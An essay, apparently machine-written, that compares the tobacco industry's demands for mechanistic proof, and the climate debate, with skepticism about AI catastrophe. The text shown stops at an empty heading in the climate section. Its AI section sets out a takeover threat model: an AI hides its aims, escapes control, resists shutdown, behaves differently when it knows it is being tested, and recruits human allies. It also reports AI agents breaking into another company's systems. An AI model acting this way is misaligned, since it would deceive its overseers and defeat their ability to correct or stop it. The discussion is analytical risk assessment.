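# Demands for Mechanistic Proof in Tobacco and Climate Denial, and the Comparison with AI Risk Skepticism

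## Kinds of evidence for a hazard, and the dispute over AI

For decades tobacco companies answered the evidence against cigarettes by pointing out that nobody had shown how smoking causes cancer. Fossil fuel interests later made related demands for certainty about the climate. Some writers now see the same demand in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. AI risk skeptics doubt that such a catastrophe is likely enough, or well enough supported, to guide policy, though many of them accept that AI does other kinds of harm. They often ask for a rigorous theory of how the catastrophe would happen before they take it seriously. The dispute is over whether that request is ordinary scientific caution or the tactic those industries used.

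A mechanism is the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. A demand for mechanism is the claim that a hazard remains unproven until someone has shown those steps. How reasonable the demand is depends a good deal on what other evidence there is for the hazard. Evidence for a hazard comes in four kinds.

### Four kinds of support

In a hypothetical town, some households heat their bedrooms with braziers, which are open pans of burning charcoal. The local doctor suspects that the braziers make people ill.

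She could start by counting. Suppose that over one winter somebody falls seriously ill in 82 of every 1,000 households with a brazier and 28 of every 1,000 without one. Counts like these are observational evidence, which is data on harm gathered without running an experiment. They can be used to calculate the relative risk, which is how many times as common a disease is among people exposed to a hazard as among people who aren't. Here it is 82 divided by 28, or about 2.9.

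She could also run an experiment, using mice as stand-ins for the townspeople. She puts some mice in a closed box with a smouldering brazier and others in an identical box with a hot-water bottle, and only the mice with the brazier die. A scale model or a computer simulation can also serve as a stand-in. An experiment gives the doctor more control than counting does, since she decides which mice breathe the fumes. But mice differ from people, so the result may not apply to the townspeople.

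Or she could work out the mechanism. Charcoal that burns with too little air gives off carbon monoxide. The gas passes from the lungs into the blood, where it binds to haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein, far more tightly than oxygen does. The brain and heart run short of oxygen, and the sleeper, who cannot smell the gas, does not wake up. A chemist or a physiologist can check each step separately.

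Suppose that nobody has yet lit a brazier indoors, and a shop has just announced that it will sell them. There are no patients to count, but a chemist could still calculate how quickly carbon monoxide would build up in a closed bedroom and warn the town before the first winter. This is theoretical prediction. It is the only one of the four kinds of evidence that can be available before any person or animal has been harmed. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because no one has observed the whole process. The chemist deserves belief because each step in her reasoning rests on chemistry and physiology that others have tested many times. A similar argument with untested steps would deserve less belief.

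Public health agencies have written rules for combining different kinds of evidence. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, judges whether a substance or activity can cause cancer in people. IARC's *Preamble* (2019) names three streams of evidence: cancer in humans, cancer in experimental animals, and mechanism. It has no separate stream for theoretical prediction. Most known human carcinogens that scientists have tested adequately in animals caused cancer in at least one species, and for some of them the animal result came before the human one. IARC therefore treats a substance that clearly causes cancer in animals as a potential hazard to people, unless there is good reason not to. Mechanistic evidence can support a finding of hazard, but it can also provide such a reason if it strongly indicates that the substance works through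 a mechanism that humans lack.

IARC also separates hazard from risk. A hazard is something capable of causing harm, and a risk is the probability that harm will follow from a given exposure. People easily confuse the two when arguing about AI. "AI could escape human control" is a claim about a hazard, while "there is a one in ten chance that it will" is a claim about a risk and needs much more evidence.

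### Why correlation can mislead, and what a mechanism adds

The doctor's figures show a correlation, in that braziers and illness tend to occur together, but not yet that braziers cause illness. J.M.S. Pearce, writing on the history of proof in medicine, quotes Samuel Johnson's complaint that physicians are especially prone "to mistake subsequence for consequence".

The correlation may be due to a confounder, a third factor that can make two things correlate when neither causes the other. Suppose braziers are harmless and damp houses cause the illness. It occurs in 100 of every 1,000 damp households and 10 of every 1,000 dry ones, whatever the heating. Poor families buy braziers because they are cheap, and poor families also tend to live in damp houses. Of every 1,000 households with a brazier, 800 are damp and 200 dry, which gives 80 cases plus 2. Of every 1,000 without, 200 are damp and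 800 dry, which gives 20 cases plus 8. The totals, 82 and 28, match what the doctor found, even though the braziers caused none of the cases.

The same arithmetic explains why a large relative risk is harder to dismiss. Damp multiplies the risk of illness by ten in this example, so it could account for a relative risk of at most ten, and only if every household with a brazier were damp and every other household dry. Explaining away a relative risk of twenty would take a confounder that multiplies the risk by at least twenty. IARC gives more weight to strong associations for this reason, but warns that a weak one may still be causal. Its reviewers also look for chance, which is most likely to produce misleading results in small studies, and for bias in how researchers collect their data. For example, families who already suspect the brazier may remember more headaches.

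Knowing the mechanism would help the doctor a great deal. Damp does not put carbon monoxide in the blood, so a blood test would distinguish the two explanations. The mechanism also implies that sealed rooms should be worse than draughty ones, which she can check, and that opening a window will help but fixing the roof will not. It also gives her a reason to think the mouse results apply to people, because mouse haemoglobin binds carbon monoxide too.

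She could make a strong case without any of this. She could compare damp households only with other damp households. She could also check whether illness rises with the hours a brazier burns and falls when families stop using one. IARC counts both patterns as support for a causal link. A mechanism alone doesn't establish a hazard either, because every step in it may be real and the effect still too small to matter, as with a brazier in an open barn.

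### From Koch's postulates to looser criteria

Medicine once had a stricter test for showing that a microbe causes a disease. *Koch's Postulates*, a page in the open textbook library LibreTexts, dates the test to 1884, when the German bacteriologists Robert Koch and Friedrich Loeffler formulated its four conditions. Investigators had to find the microbe in the sick and not in the healthy, grow it in pure culture, produce the disease by giving the cultured microbe to a healthy animal, and recover the same microbe from that animal. Koch used the postulates to establish the causes of anthrax and tuberculosis.

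The test suits diseases in which one germ produces one illness fairly quickly, but it suits lung cancer badly. Lung cancer has no germ to isolate, many smokers never develop it, some non-smokers do, and a tumour can appear more than twenty years after first exposure. No one could ethically run the decisive experiment on people. The rules needed changes even for infectious disease, and scientists were already using a modified set for viruses by 1937. Evans (1976), in *Causation and Disease*, traced the successive revisions for viruses, cancer and chronic illness, and urged his colleagues to keep adapting their guidelines to new knowledge.

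The revision that matters most here came out of the smoking debate. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, describe how public health scientists argued through the 1950s over what could count as proof. In 1959 a group of leading epidemiologists and statisticians answered critics who wanted to wait for the last piece of evidence. Such a doctrine, they wrote, "would be a novel one for science". Five years later an expert committee convened by the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, judged the evidence against five stated criteria:

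- consistency: different studies find the same association;
- strength: the relative risk is large;
- specificity: the exposure goes with this disease in particular;
- temporality: the exposure comes first;
- coherence: the association fits everything else that scientists know, including biology, trends in death rates, and whether heavier exposure brings more disease.

The statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave a similar list in a 1965 lecture. In these criteria, mechanism is one part of coherence, and it can strengthen a case but is not required. The 1964 committee named smoking as a cause of cancer of the larynx although nobody had reported trying to produce that cancer in animals with tobacco smoke.

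The looser criteria were still strict. Parascandola and his co-authors examined how the 1964 committee and a successor in 1982 handled four cancers, and found that neither made a causal claim where the pooled odds ratio, a close relative of relative risk, was below 3. Both declined to call smoking a cause of bladder cancer, though scientists have since clearly linked the two. The committees used the criteria to guide expert judgment rather than replace it, and they applied them unevenly. The 1964 committee discussed specificity and temporality for lung cancer but not for the other three.

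All five criteria are awkward to apply to AI because they test an association that somebody has already observed. Medical researchers stopped insisting on a laboratory demonstration, but they could still count sick people.

### The argument for AI catastrophe

In outline, the argument is that developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust it repeatedly so that it scores better on some measure, such as people's ratings of its answers. The measure never quite matches what the developers want. A system with high ratings may have learned to be helpful or only to look helpful, and developers cannot tell which from the ratings alone. So training can produce a system with aims that its makers did not intend. In a weak system this is a nuisance that developers can notice and correct. A system more capable than its supervisors would be harder to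 correct, because almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off or retrain it. Such a system could work this out and act on it, by hiding what it was doing or escaping its operators' control. If people then failed to regain control, the loss could be permanent.

A small case shows how an unintended aim can arise. Researchers trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program went to the old place instead. During training, getting the coin and going to that place had earned identical scores.

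Two researchers made the larger argument in public in November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Geoffrey Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks, the technology behind current AI, and Paul Christiano developed the method of training systems on human ratings. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and that Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that such a system might be hard to stop because it could recruit human allies and obscure whether a crisis was the fault of the AI, the company or the government trying to shut the AI down. He added that systems can already recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may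 not carry over to ordinary use.

People who accept the argument disagree about how much follows from it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. The institute holds that nothing caps AI at human ability, that AI far beyond that level would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. It expects extinction if such AI is built with anything like current methods. Christiano is less categorical. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year, though he was not forecasting that it would overthrow one. He also thought that no single current approach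 had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control.

Small disagreements about the steps compound. Someone who gives each of four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the whole chain about 41 percent, while someone who gives each step 50 percent gives the chain about 6 percent.

No AI catastrophe has happened, but there have been smaller failures of control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, before people stopped them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment of that breach by 40 experts working under a United Nations mandate. The experts found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in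 a real system. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) lists the absence of a catastrophe among the reasons people give for thinking there is plenty of time. A clean record is evidence of safety only if the harm has had a chance to appear. IARC will not accept follow-up periods much shorter than about 30 years as evidence that a substance is safe, because cancers can take that long to develop. The argument about AI mostly concerns systems more capable than today's, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against it. But the focus on future systems also means that the argument lacks the kind of evidence that established tobacco's harm. It rests largely on theoretical prediction, with some support from constructed tests, in which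 researchers build artificial situations to see whether an AI system will misbehave. The chemist who warned about braziers could cite settled science for every link in the causal chain. Nobody can yet do that for the step from an unintended aim to a lasting loss of human control, so a skeptic can reasonably ask for more evidence there.

A skeptic's demand for evidence can also be unreasonable. Honest skeptics want to understand the subject better, and good enough evidence can end their doubt. The researcher Seth Baum uses the term "politicized skepticism" for public doubt meant to achieve something else, such as preventing regulation of a profitable product.

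"Nobody has shown how an AI system would actually take control" might come from a computer scientist who wants to see the steps, or from a lobbyist who hopes that no one ever produces them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish instead between "denialists", who dismiss the danger altogether, and "skeptics", who accept some risk but question its extent. This distinction is easier to apply, because a listener can usually tell which position a speaker holds, while motive is harder to detect. They set out to reveal the motivations of the critics they survey, but some pages later they concede that they cannot in good faith say whether any particular skeptic's argument has an ulterior motive.

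## How the tobacco industry used the missing mechanism

Lung cancer was rare in 1920. In England and Wales, doctors recorded 612 deaths from it in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Some physicians thought better diagnosis explained the rise, while others blamed car exhaust, tarred roads or tobacco. By the end of the 1950s, researchers had built a strong case against cigarettes from statistics on illness and death. They still could not explain how smoke turns a healthy lung cell into a tumour, and the tobacco companies emphasized that gap.

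### The evidence by 1959

Two of the first large studies appeared in 1950. Both used the case-control design, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) reported on interviews with 649 men with lung cancer in twenty London hospitals. For each one, the interviewers also questioned a man of about the same age, usually in the same hospital, who had a disease other than cancer. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer (0.3 percent) had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the other men (4.2 percent).

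The difference looks small because nearly every man in the study smoked. The ratio of smokers to non-smokers shows it more clearly. It was 647 to 2 among the cancer patients, or about 324, and 622 to 27 among the others, or about 23. Dividing 324 by 23 gives an odds ratio of 14, which is close to the relative risk when a disease is uncommon. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) gives the same figure and points out that epidemiologists had no such method in 1950, so nobody who read the paper then saw the number. The figure is also imprecise, because only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers. If there had been four, it would have been 7. But the amounts smoked were further evidence of a link. Among the men who smoked, 26.0 percent of the cancer patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 percent of the others.

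Doll and Hill looked carefully for errors. An interviewer who suspected tobacco might have pressed the cancer patients harder about their smoking. But the interviewers had also wrongly believed that 209 other patients had lung cancer, and the smoking histories they took from those patients resembled those of people without the disease. Doll and Hill also considered whether something else might both lead people to smoke and give them lung cancer decades later, but they could not think of anything. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease. On the mechanism, they wrote, "As to the nature of the carcinogen we have no evidence." The only candidate they suggested was arsenic, perhaps from insecticides used on the tobacco crop.

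Ernest Wynder started the American study as a medical student and conducted it with the surgeon Evarts Graham. Of their 605 men with lung cancer, 51.2 percent had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day for the past 20 years, compared with 19.1 percent of other male hospital patients of the same ages. Thun puts the study's relative risk at nearly 7. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* quotes the pair's cautious conclusion that "excessive and prolonged use" of tobacco "seems to be an important factor".

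A case-control study depends on patients' memories and on the choice of people to compare them with. A cohort study avoids much of this difficulty because researchers record the habits of people who don't yet have the disease, then wait to see who dies of what. Burney (1959) summarised three cohort studies in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, an official statement he made as US Surgeon General.

| Cohort study | People followed | Length | Lung cancer death rate |
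|---|---|---|---|
| Doll and Hill | 40,701 British doctors | 4½ years | 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 166 among men smoking more than 25 cigarettes a day |
| Hammond and Horn | 187,783 white American men aged 50 to 69 | 44 months | 12.8 per 100,000 among men who never smoked, 127.2 among men who smoked only cigarettes |
| Dorn | 249,000 holders of US government life insurance | 2½ years | About 10 times as high among regular cigarette smokers as among non-smokers |

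The risk also fell when people quit smoking. In Hammond and Horn's study, men who smoked less than a pack a day died of confirmed lung cancer at a rate of 57.6 per 100,000. Among men who had smoked that much but quit at least ten years earlier, the rate was 8.3. In 1964, the Surgeon General's expert committee combined seven cohort studies and counted 1,833 lung cancer deaths among cigarette smokers. If the smokers had died of lung cancer at the same rate as non-smokers, there would have been about 170.

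Burney named smoking as the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer, though he admitted that the mechanism of cancer growth in the lung "has never been demonstrated". He could offer a plausible outline. Tobacco tar contains chemicals that cause cancer in animals. Mucus carries inhaled tar up the airways but stalls where the lining has lost the tiny hairs that push it along, leaving the tar against the cells there. Burney called this outline theoretical because nobody had followed the whole process from smoke to tumour in a human being.

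### The industry's reply

An experiment on mice prompted the companies' joint campaign. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and their colleague Adele Croninger reported that they had painted cigarette tar on the skin of mice for an average of 71 weeks, and that about half of the mice had developed tumours, some of them cancers. They had collected the tar with a machine that smoked cigarettes roughly as people do, which answered a complaint that earlier experimenters had burned their tobacco at the wrong temperature.

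Newspapers covered the mouse experiments extensively. On January 4, 1954, the companies responded with *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The sponsors, a group of manufacturers, growers and warehouse owners, wrote that cancer researchers did not regard the experiments as conclusive. They cited "distinguished authorities" for the view that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They added that the statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life.

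Evidence against that last argument soon appeared. Burney describes a Massachusetts study that compared many facts about patients' lives and found four associated with lung cancer: heavy smoking, frequent or chronic respiratory illness, heavy drinking and outdoor work. Smoking had by far the strongest association. About four-fifths of the lung cancer patients had been heavy smokers, while only a third had the respiratory conditions.

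The advertisement also announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which was to fund research under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity". The companies chose Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the country's main cancer charity. According to *A Scientific Gymnastic Feat*, The Parrot and the Igloo's collection of notes on the campaign, the industry's public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, housed the committee one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building and supplied its executive director. The firm also helped a journalist write an article called "Smoke Without Fear" and sent more than 350,000 reprints to the press. In that article Little argued that if smoke in the lungs were a sure-fire cause of cancer, everybody would have had it long ago. No researcher had said that smoke always caused cancer. Doll and Hill's heaviest smokers died of lung cancer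 far more often than non-smokers, but most did not die of it.

Little told magazine readers in 1957 that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" had settled the charges. In a lawsuit three years later, he testified that his committee had not studied tobacco smoke, since nobody had proved that it caused cancer. He had also declined to fund animal experiments, arguing that their results applied only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology. Nobody could run the experiments on people, so it is hard to see what evidence would have satisfied him.

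The industry's favourite phrase for the human evidence was "statistical association". Hammond and Horn, whose cohort study the American Cancer Society had paid for, judged in 1954 that the associations "reflect cause and effect relationships", as quoted in the Society's *The Study That Helped Spur the US Stop Smoking Movement*. By June 1955 they were reporting that proven lung cancer occurred 90 times as often among men who smoked 40 cigarettes a day as among non-smokers. The Research Committee's chairman, Timothy Hartnett, replied that the study did not establish any cause and effect, according to *Cause of Lung Cancer*, a newspaper report from that month.

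The term "statistical association" is accurate, since every relative risk is one. But using it also encouraged people to disregard what more could be learned about the association, even though researchers had checked whether it was large, whether it grew with the number of cigarettes smoked, and whether it faded after people quit.

In 1962 the tobacco industry was given a say in who would judge the evidence on smoking for the government. Parascandola and colleagues recount that the Surgeon General's office listed about 150 scientists who had taken no public position on smoking, then let several organisations, including the companies' lobbying arm, the Tobacco Institute, strike off any name for any reason. In 1964 the ten people chosen, only one of them an epidemiologist, named smoking as a cause of lung cancer without a written dissent, even though attempts to produce lung tumours in animals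 with tobacco smoke had failed, except possibly in dogs. The companies' side took its case to Congress in 1965, in testimony that a 2025 paper on AI later used, and in 1968 the Tobacco Institute was still telling the public that there was no scientific proof against cigarettes.

The argument changed little over the next two decades, though the wording did. *Cigarette Smoking and Statistical Correlations* (Rothstein, 2023) quotes the chairman of R. J. Reynolds, who said in 1981 that the campaign against tobacco rested on "statistical inferences unsupported by clinical findings". In its annual report for 1990, Philip Morris acknowledged that smoking was a "risk factor" for lung cancer on the grounds that "a statistical relationship exists", but did not say that smoking caused the disease. R. J. Reynolds came closest to a pure demand for mechanism in a letter that year to the principal of an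 elementary school. The letter said that scientists did not know the cause or causes of the diseases reported to be associated with smoking, and encouraged him to tell his fifth-grade pupils so.

### Scientists who doubted in good faith

Rothstein describes how the tobacco companies took over this distrust of statistics from biomedical scientists and physicians committed to laboratory work, who refused to accept correlations as compelling evidence of cause. Many government health agencies and medical charities shared this view. In Britain, Sir Ernest Kennaway had pointed to cigarettes after a long study of post-mortem certificates, published in 1947. According to *Medicine and the Public*, his work carried little weight because few people at the time saw statistical correlation as a legitimate kind of explanation.

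Habit also played a part, since most doctors smoked. Thun quotes Doll's remark that the ubiquity of smoking had "dulled the collective sense" that it might be dangerous. Doll and Hill were smokers and had expected the cause of lung cancer to be road tar or car exhaust. Graham, a heavy smoker, had sincere doubts and saw no need for Wynder's study when Wynder first proposed it, but he let it go ahead and accepted its findings. He gave up cigarettes in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

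Some doubters had technical objections that deserved an answer. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, noticed that the cohort studies linked smoking to a wide variety of diseases, many of which nobody supposed had the same cause as cancer. He thought it more likely that something was wrong with the samples, or that non-smokers were hardier people, than that one habit could do so many kinds of damage. This was not obviously wrong in the 1950s, but later research showed that smoking does cause heart disease, stroke, chronic lung disease and several cancers, which explains the range of diseases in the studies.

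The most distinguished doubter was Ronald Fisher, who had developed much of modern statistics, including the theory of randomised experiments. In these experiments, chance decides who receives a treatment, so the groups do not differ systematically in other ways. Smokers had chosen to smoke rather than being assigned to at random, and Fisher argued in letters and articles from 1957 that their genes might have influenced that choice. If the same genes also made people prone to lung cancer, smokers would get the disease more often even if cigarettes were harmless. The genes would play the same role as the damp in the brazier example.

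Fisher had some data from German twins. About a quarter of the identical pairs differed distinctly in their smoking, compared with about half of the fraternal pairs. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so this suggested that genes influence who smokes. He also seized on a finding in Doll and Hill's first paper that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not. Doll and Hill had reported this themselves and could not explain it. The 1964 committee later found that risk rose with inhalation in most of the studies with adequate data.

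Fisher was also a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, the British industry's research body, and he smoked a pipe. Either fact might have affected his judgement, but his distrust of uncontrolled comparisons was consistent with his life's work, and it is hard to say how much the money mattered. His argument can be judged either way. The companies mostly said that the case was unproven, but Fisher proposed a definite alternative, so other people could work out what would have to be true if he was right.

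### How common would Fisher's gene have to be?

Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, did so with five colleagues in 1959, in the same review in which they rejected waiting for the last piece of evidence. Two of the five were Wynder and Hammond, so the group was hardly neutral, but its main argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene multiplies its carriers' risk of lung cancer by *R*. Let *p* be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *q* the share of non-smokers. If a person without the gene has a risk of 1 unit, the average smoker has a risk of 1 + *p*(*R* − 1) and the average non-smoker has a risk of 1 + *q*(*R* − 1). The relative risk that a study would find is therefore:

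(1 + *p*(*R* − 1)) ÷ (1 + *q*(*R* − 1))

This can never exceed *p* ÷ *q*, however large *R* is. So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers and the gene explains the whole difference, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

The gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10 percent of non-smokers carry it, at least 90 percent of smokers must carry it. If 12 percent of non-smokers carry it, 108 percent of smokers would have to, which is impossible. Even in the first case, the gene would need an enormous effect. If it multiplied the risk of lung cancer by ten, smokers' relative risk would be only 4.8, and if it multiplied the risk by a hundred, their relative risk would be 8.3. The requirement is even stricter for heavy smokers. Hammond and Horn found that their rate of confirmed lung cancer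 was 64 times that of non-smokers, which would mean that fewer than one non-smoker in sixty carried the gene.

Fisher's twin data fell far short of showing this. They indicated that genes have some influence on smoking but contained no information about cancer. His hypothesis also needed extra assumptions to explain several other facts. The death rate from lung cancer among white American men rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956, far too fast for genetic change in the population, so something in the environment had to account for it. The 1964 committee's chapter *Cancer* adds that men died of lung cancer 1.5 times as often as women in 1930 and more than six times as often by about 1960. Quitting cigarettes does not alter anyone's genes, so Fisher also had to suppose that people who managed to quit had been genetically safer all along. The committee called this family of explanations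 the constitutional hypothesis and, in a separate section, tested it against death rates, tobacco tars, pipe and cigar smoking, and the experience of ex-smokers.

None of this proves that smoking causes cancer, but a doubter can use it to work out what kind of confounder to look for. Nobody has found one. In 2008, geneticists found variants that are more common both in heavy smokers and in people with lung cancer, much as Fisher had imagined, but each copy raises the odds of the disease by only about 30 percent. The most direct test compares identical twins of whom only one smokes. The twins have the same genes, so Fisher's hypothesis predicts no difference in their risk of lung cancer. Hjelmborg and colleagues studied such pairs in the Nordic countries and reported in 2017 that the smoking twin was about five times as likely to develop the disease.

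Cornfield and his colleagues thus answered the most serious objection to the human evidence without knowing the mechanism.

### What happened when the evidence arrived

The industry had asked for experiments, and over the next four decades scientists supplied several. In the first, they painted tar on the backs of mice. It was reasonable to object that this is not the same as smoking. Little and others said the missing evidence was an animal that had inhaled smoke and developed the kind of lung cancer common in people, and for years they were right. Rats and mice are poor stand-ins for smokers because they live only two or three years and breathe through their noses, which filter out much of the smoke.

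In February 1970 the pathologist Oscar Auerbach and Cuyler Hammond announced the results of an experiment in which 86 beagles had inhaled cigarette smoke through tubes in their windpipes, some for more than two years. Several dogs developed lung tumours, and two of the dogs that smoked most had early cancers of the bronchi, the large airways where many human smokers' tumours begin. These results met the tobacco industry's own standard of evidence. TIME's *Smoking and Cancer--in Dogs* opens by recalling the industry's position that there was no evidence smoking caused lung cancer without an animal that had developed the disease from smoking.

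The Tobacco Institute rejected the dog experiment. It demanded an independent review of the tissue and objected that a dog breathing through a tube in its throat does not smoke as a person does. These complaints had some substance. Auerbach and Hammond had gone to the press before a journal published their paper, and they had found only two early bronchial cancers. But the Institute could have raised its objection to the tube before the experiment, since it concerned the method rather than the result, and dogs cannot be made to smoke as people do. Scientists at the British company Gallaher were more impressed. Their research manager told his managing director in a private memo that April that the experiment had proved beyond reasonable doubt that smoke causes cancer in dogs' lungs, and that it very probably does so in people's.

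The last large gap to close was in the chemistry. In 1955 a researcher had found benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot that causes cancer, in cigarette smoke. The body converts it into an active form that sticks to DNA. About 60 percent of lung cancers have a mutation in p53, a gene whose protein stops damaged cells from dividing, and the mutations cluster at a few places. In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of where the chemical attaches to this gene. They treated human cells in the laboratory, including cells from the lining of the airways, with the active form and mapped where it attached, one DNA letter at a time. It attached most strongly at three sites, all of which are commonly mutated in lung tumours.

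This experiment, 46 years after Doll and Hill's first paper, showed a specific chemical from cigarette smoke damaging a specific gene at the sites where the gene is mutated in smokers' tumours. It still did not show every step from smoking to cancer, because the cells were in a dish and did not become tumours. A scientist could also ask whether mutations cluster at those sites because the chemical damages the gene there, or because mutations elsewhere in the gene give a cell less of an advantage and so turn up less often in cancers.

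Bitton and colleagues searched the companies' internal files and reported in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the industry had followed p53 research closely. They also reported that scientists with industry funding or other ties to the companies had published papers disputing the link, and had not always disclosed those ties. Readers who did not know about the ties could easily have mistaken part of the industry's defence for independent criticism, although the dispute over how to interpret the mutations was legitimate and industry funding does not make a paper wrong.

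The companies' public position hardly changed. In 1998, two years after the *Science* paper, a senior scientist at R. J. Reynolds testified that it was "not scientifically established" that smoking by itself causes disease. When asked whether anyone had died from smoking cigarettes, the chairman of Philip Morris said he did not know.

Each new result was incomplete, because any mechanism can be described in finer detail. Someone who knows that tar causes tumours can ask which chemical in it is responsible, then which gene the chemical damages, then how the damaged cell escapes the body's other defences. Scientists ask these questions to learn the answers, but the questions become an obstacle when someone insists that nobody may call cigarettes a cause of cancer until all of them are answered.

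### Admissions from inside the industry

In 1958 Patrick O'Neil-Dunne, technical director of the British cigarette maker Rothmans, departed from the industry's position by saying in Toronto that nobody could any longer refute the "enormous weight of statistical evidence" linking lung cancer with heavy smoking. TIME's *The Filter War* attributes his frankness to Rothmans' attempt to break into the Canadian market with a filter cigarette that it said delivered less tar than its rivals, which made smokers who feared cancer potential customers. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee replied that the American industry's position was unchanged, and that the evidence did not support the theory that cigarette smoke contained anything "known to cause human lung cancer".

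Other admissions stayed private. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers for the company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Three years later his colleague Alan Rodgman found several suspected carcinogens in the smoke of the company's Camel cigarettes and wrote that Reynolds needed a way to remove them. In 1958 scientists from British American Tobacco visited leading researchers inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer.

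These documents do not show that every executive lied from the start. A lawyer who had represented the industry recalled that many officials in 1953 thought the charges were unfounded and expected them to collapse. That belief became harder to excuse each year that the companies' own scientists told them otherwise. In 1970 Philip Morris's director of research wrote that the industry was interested in "evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that cigarettes cause disease. Someone trying to find out whether cigarettes were dangerous would also have wanted the evidence that they were. Baum's term politicized skepticism describes this selective interest in evidence. Historians have better evidence of motive here than guesswork, because the companies recorded their motives in files that courts later forced them to hand over.

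S. J. Green, who had directed research at British American Tobacco, wrote in an internal paper in 1976 that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay," and called it the usual first reaction of the guilty. He thought that law and politics had never required such proof, and that governments should do what was reasonable in the circumstances. "Always" is too strong, since Fisher and Berkson asked for better evidence and were not simply trying to delay action. But Green is a good witness to how the tobacco industry used the demand, because he knew the industry from the inside.

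The Liggett Group, the smallest of the major American manufacturers, publicly conceded as part of a 1997 legal settlement that smoking causes cancer. The larger companies settled with 46 states in November 1998. In October 1999, Philip Morris said on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer. Four months later, in a letter sent on its behalf, the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that this statement was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

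## What climate denial demanded when the mechanism was already known

The death statistics on smoking came decades before the mechanism was known, but in climate science the mechanism came first. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide could warm the Earth, and almost a century passed before researchers could show that people were warming it. The coal, oil and gas industries could hardly object that the mechanism was unknown, so they pointed to other gaps in the evidence.

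### Arrhenius's calculation

Sunlight passes through the air easily and warms the ground. The ground gives off heat as infrared radiation, and water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of it. These gases radiate heat in all directions, including back down. When people add carbon dioxide to the air, the Earth loses less heat to space than it gains from the sun, and it warms until the two are equal again.

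Physicists had understood the outline of the greenhouse effect for decades when Svante Arrhenius calculated its size in 1896, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*. (Carbonic acid was then a name for carbon dioxide.) He needed to know how much heat carbon dioxide and water vapour each absorb, but the apparatus to measure this directly was too expensive for him, so he used measurements of moonlight by the American astronomer Samuel Langley. Arrhenius reasoned that the moon is about as warm as the Earth and so gives off similar heat. Its rays cross more air, and so more carbon dioxide, when it is low in the sky, and the amount of water vapour in their path varies with the humidity. By comparing observations from different conditions, he could estimate how much each gas absorbed in 21 parts of the spectrum.

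He then calculated, for each season and every ten degrees of latitude, the temperature at which the Earth would lose as much heat as it received. Doubling the carbon dioxide raised that temperature by about 5 to 6°C. Multiplying it by 1.5 raised the temperature by about 3.4°C, and multiplying it by 1.5 a second time added roughly the same amount. Climate scientists still use a rule of this form, in which multiplying carbon dioxide by the same factor adds roughly the same warming each time.

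Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. He quoted his colleague Arvid Högbom, who estimated that burning coal each year added carbon dioxide equal to about a thousandth of the amount already in the air, and that the weathering of rocks removed about as much. Arrhenius did not predict in this paper that burning coal would warm the climate, though he did in later work. He calculated the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature from theory, without an observed case to check it against. The calculation was also incomplete, because he assumed that clouds, winds and ocean currents would not change.

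### How much warming?

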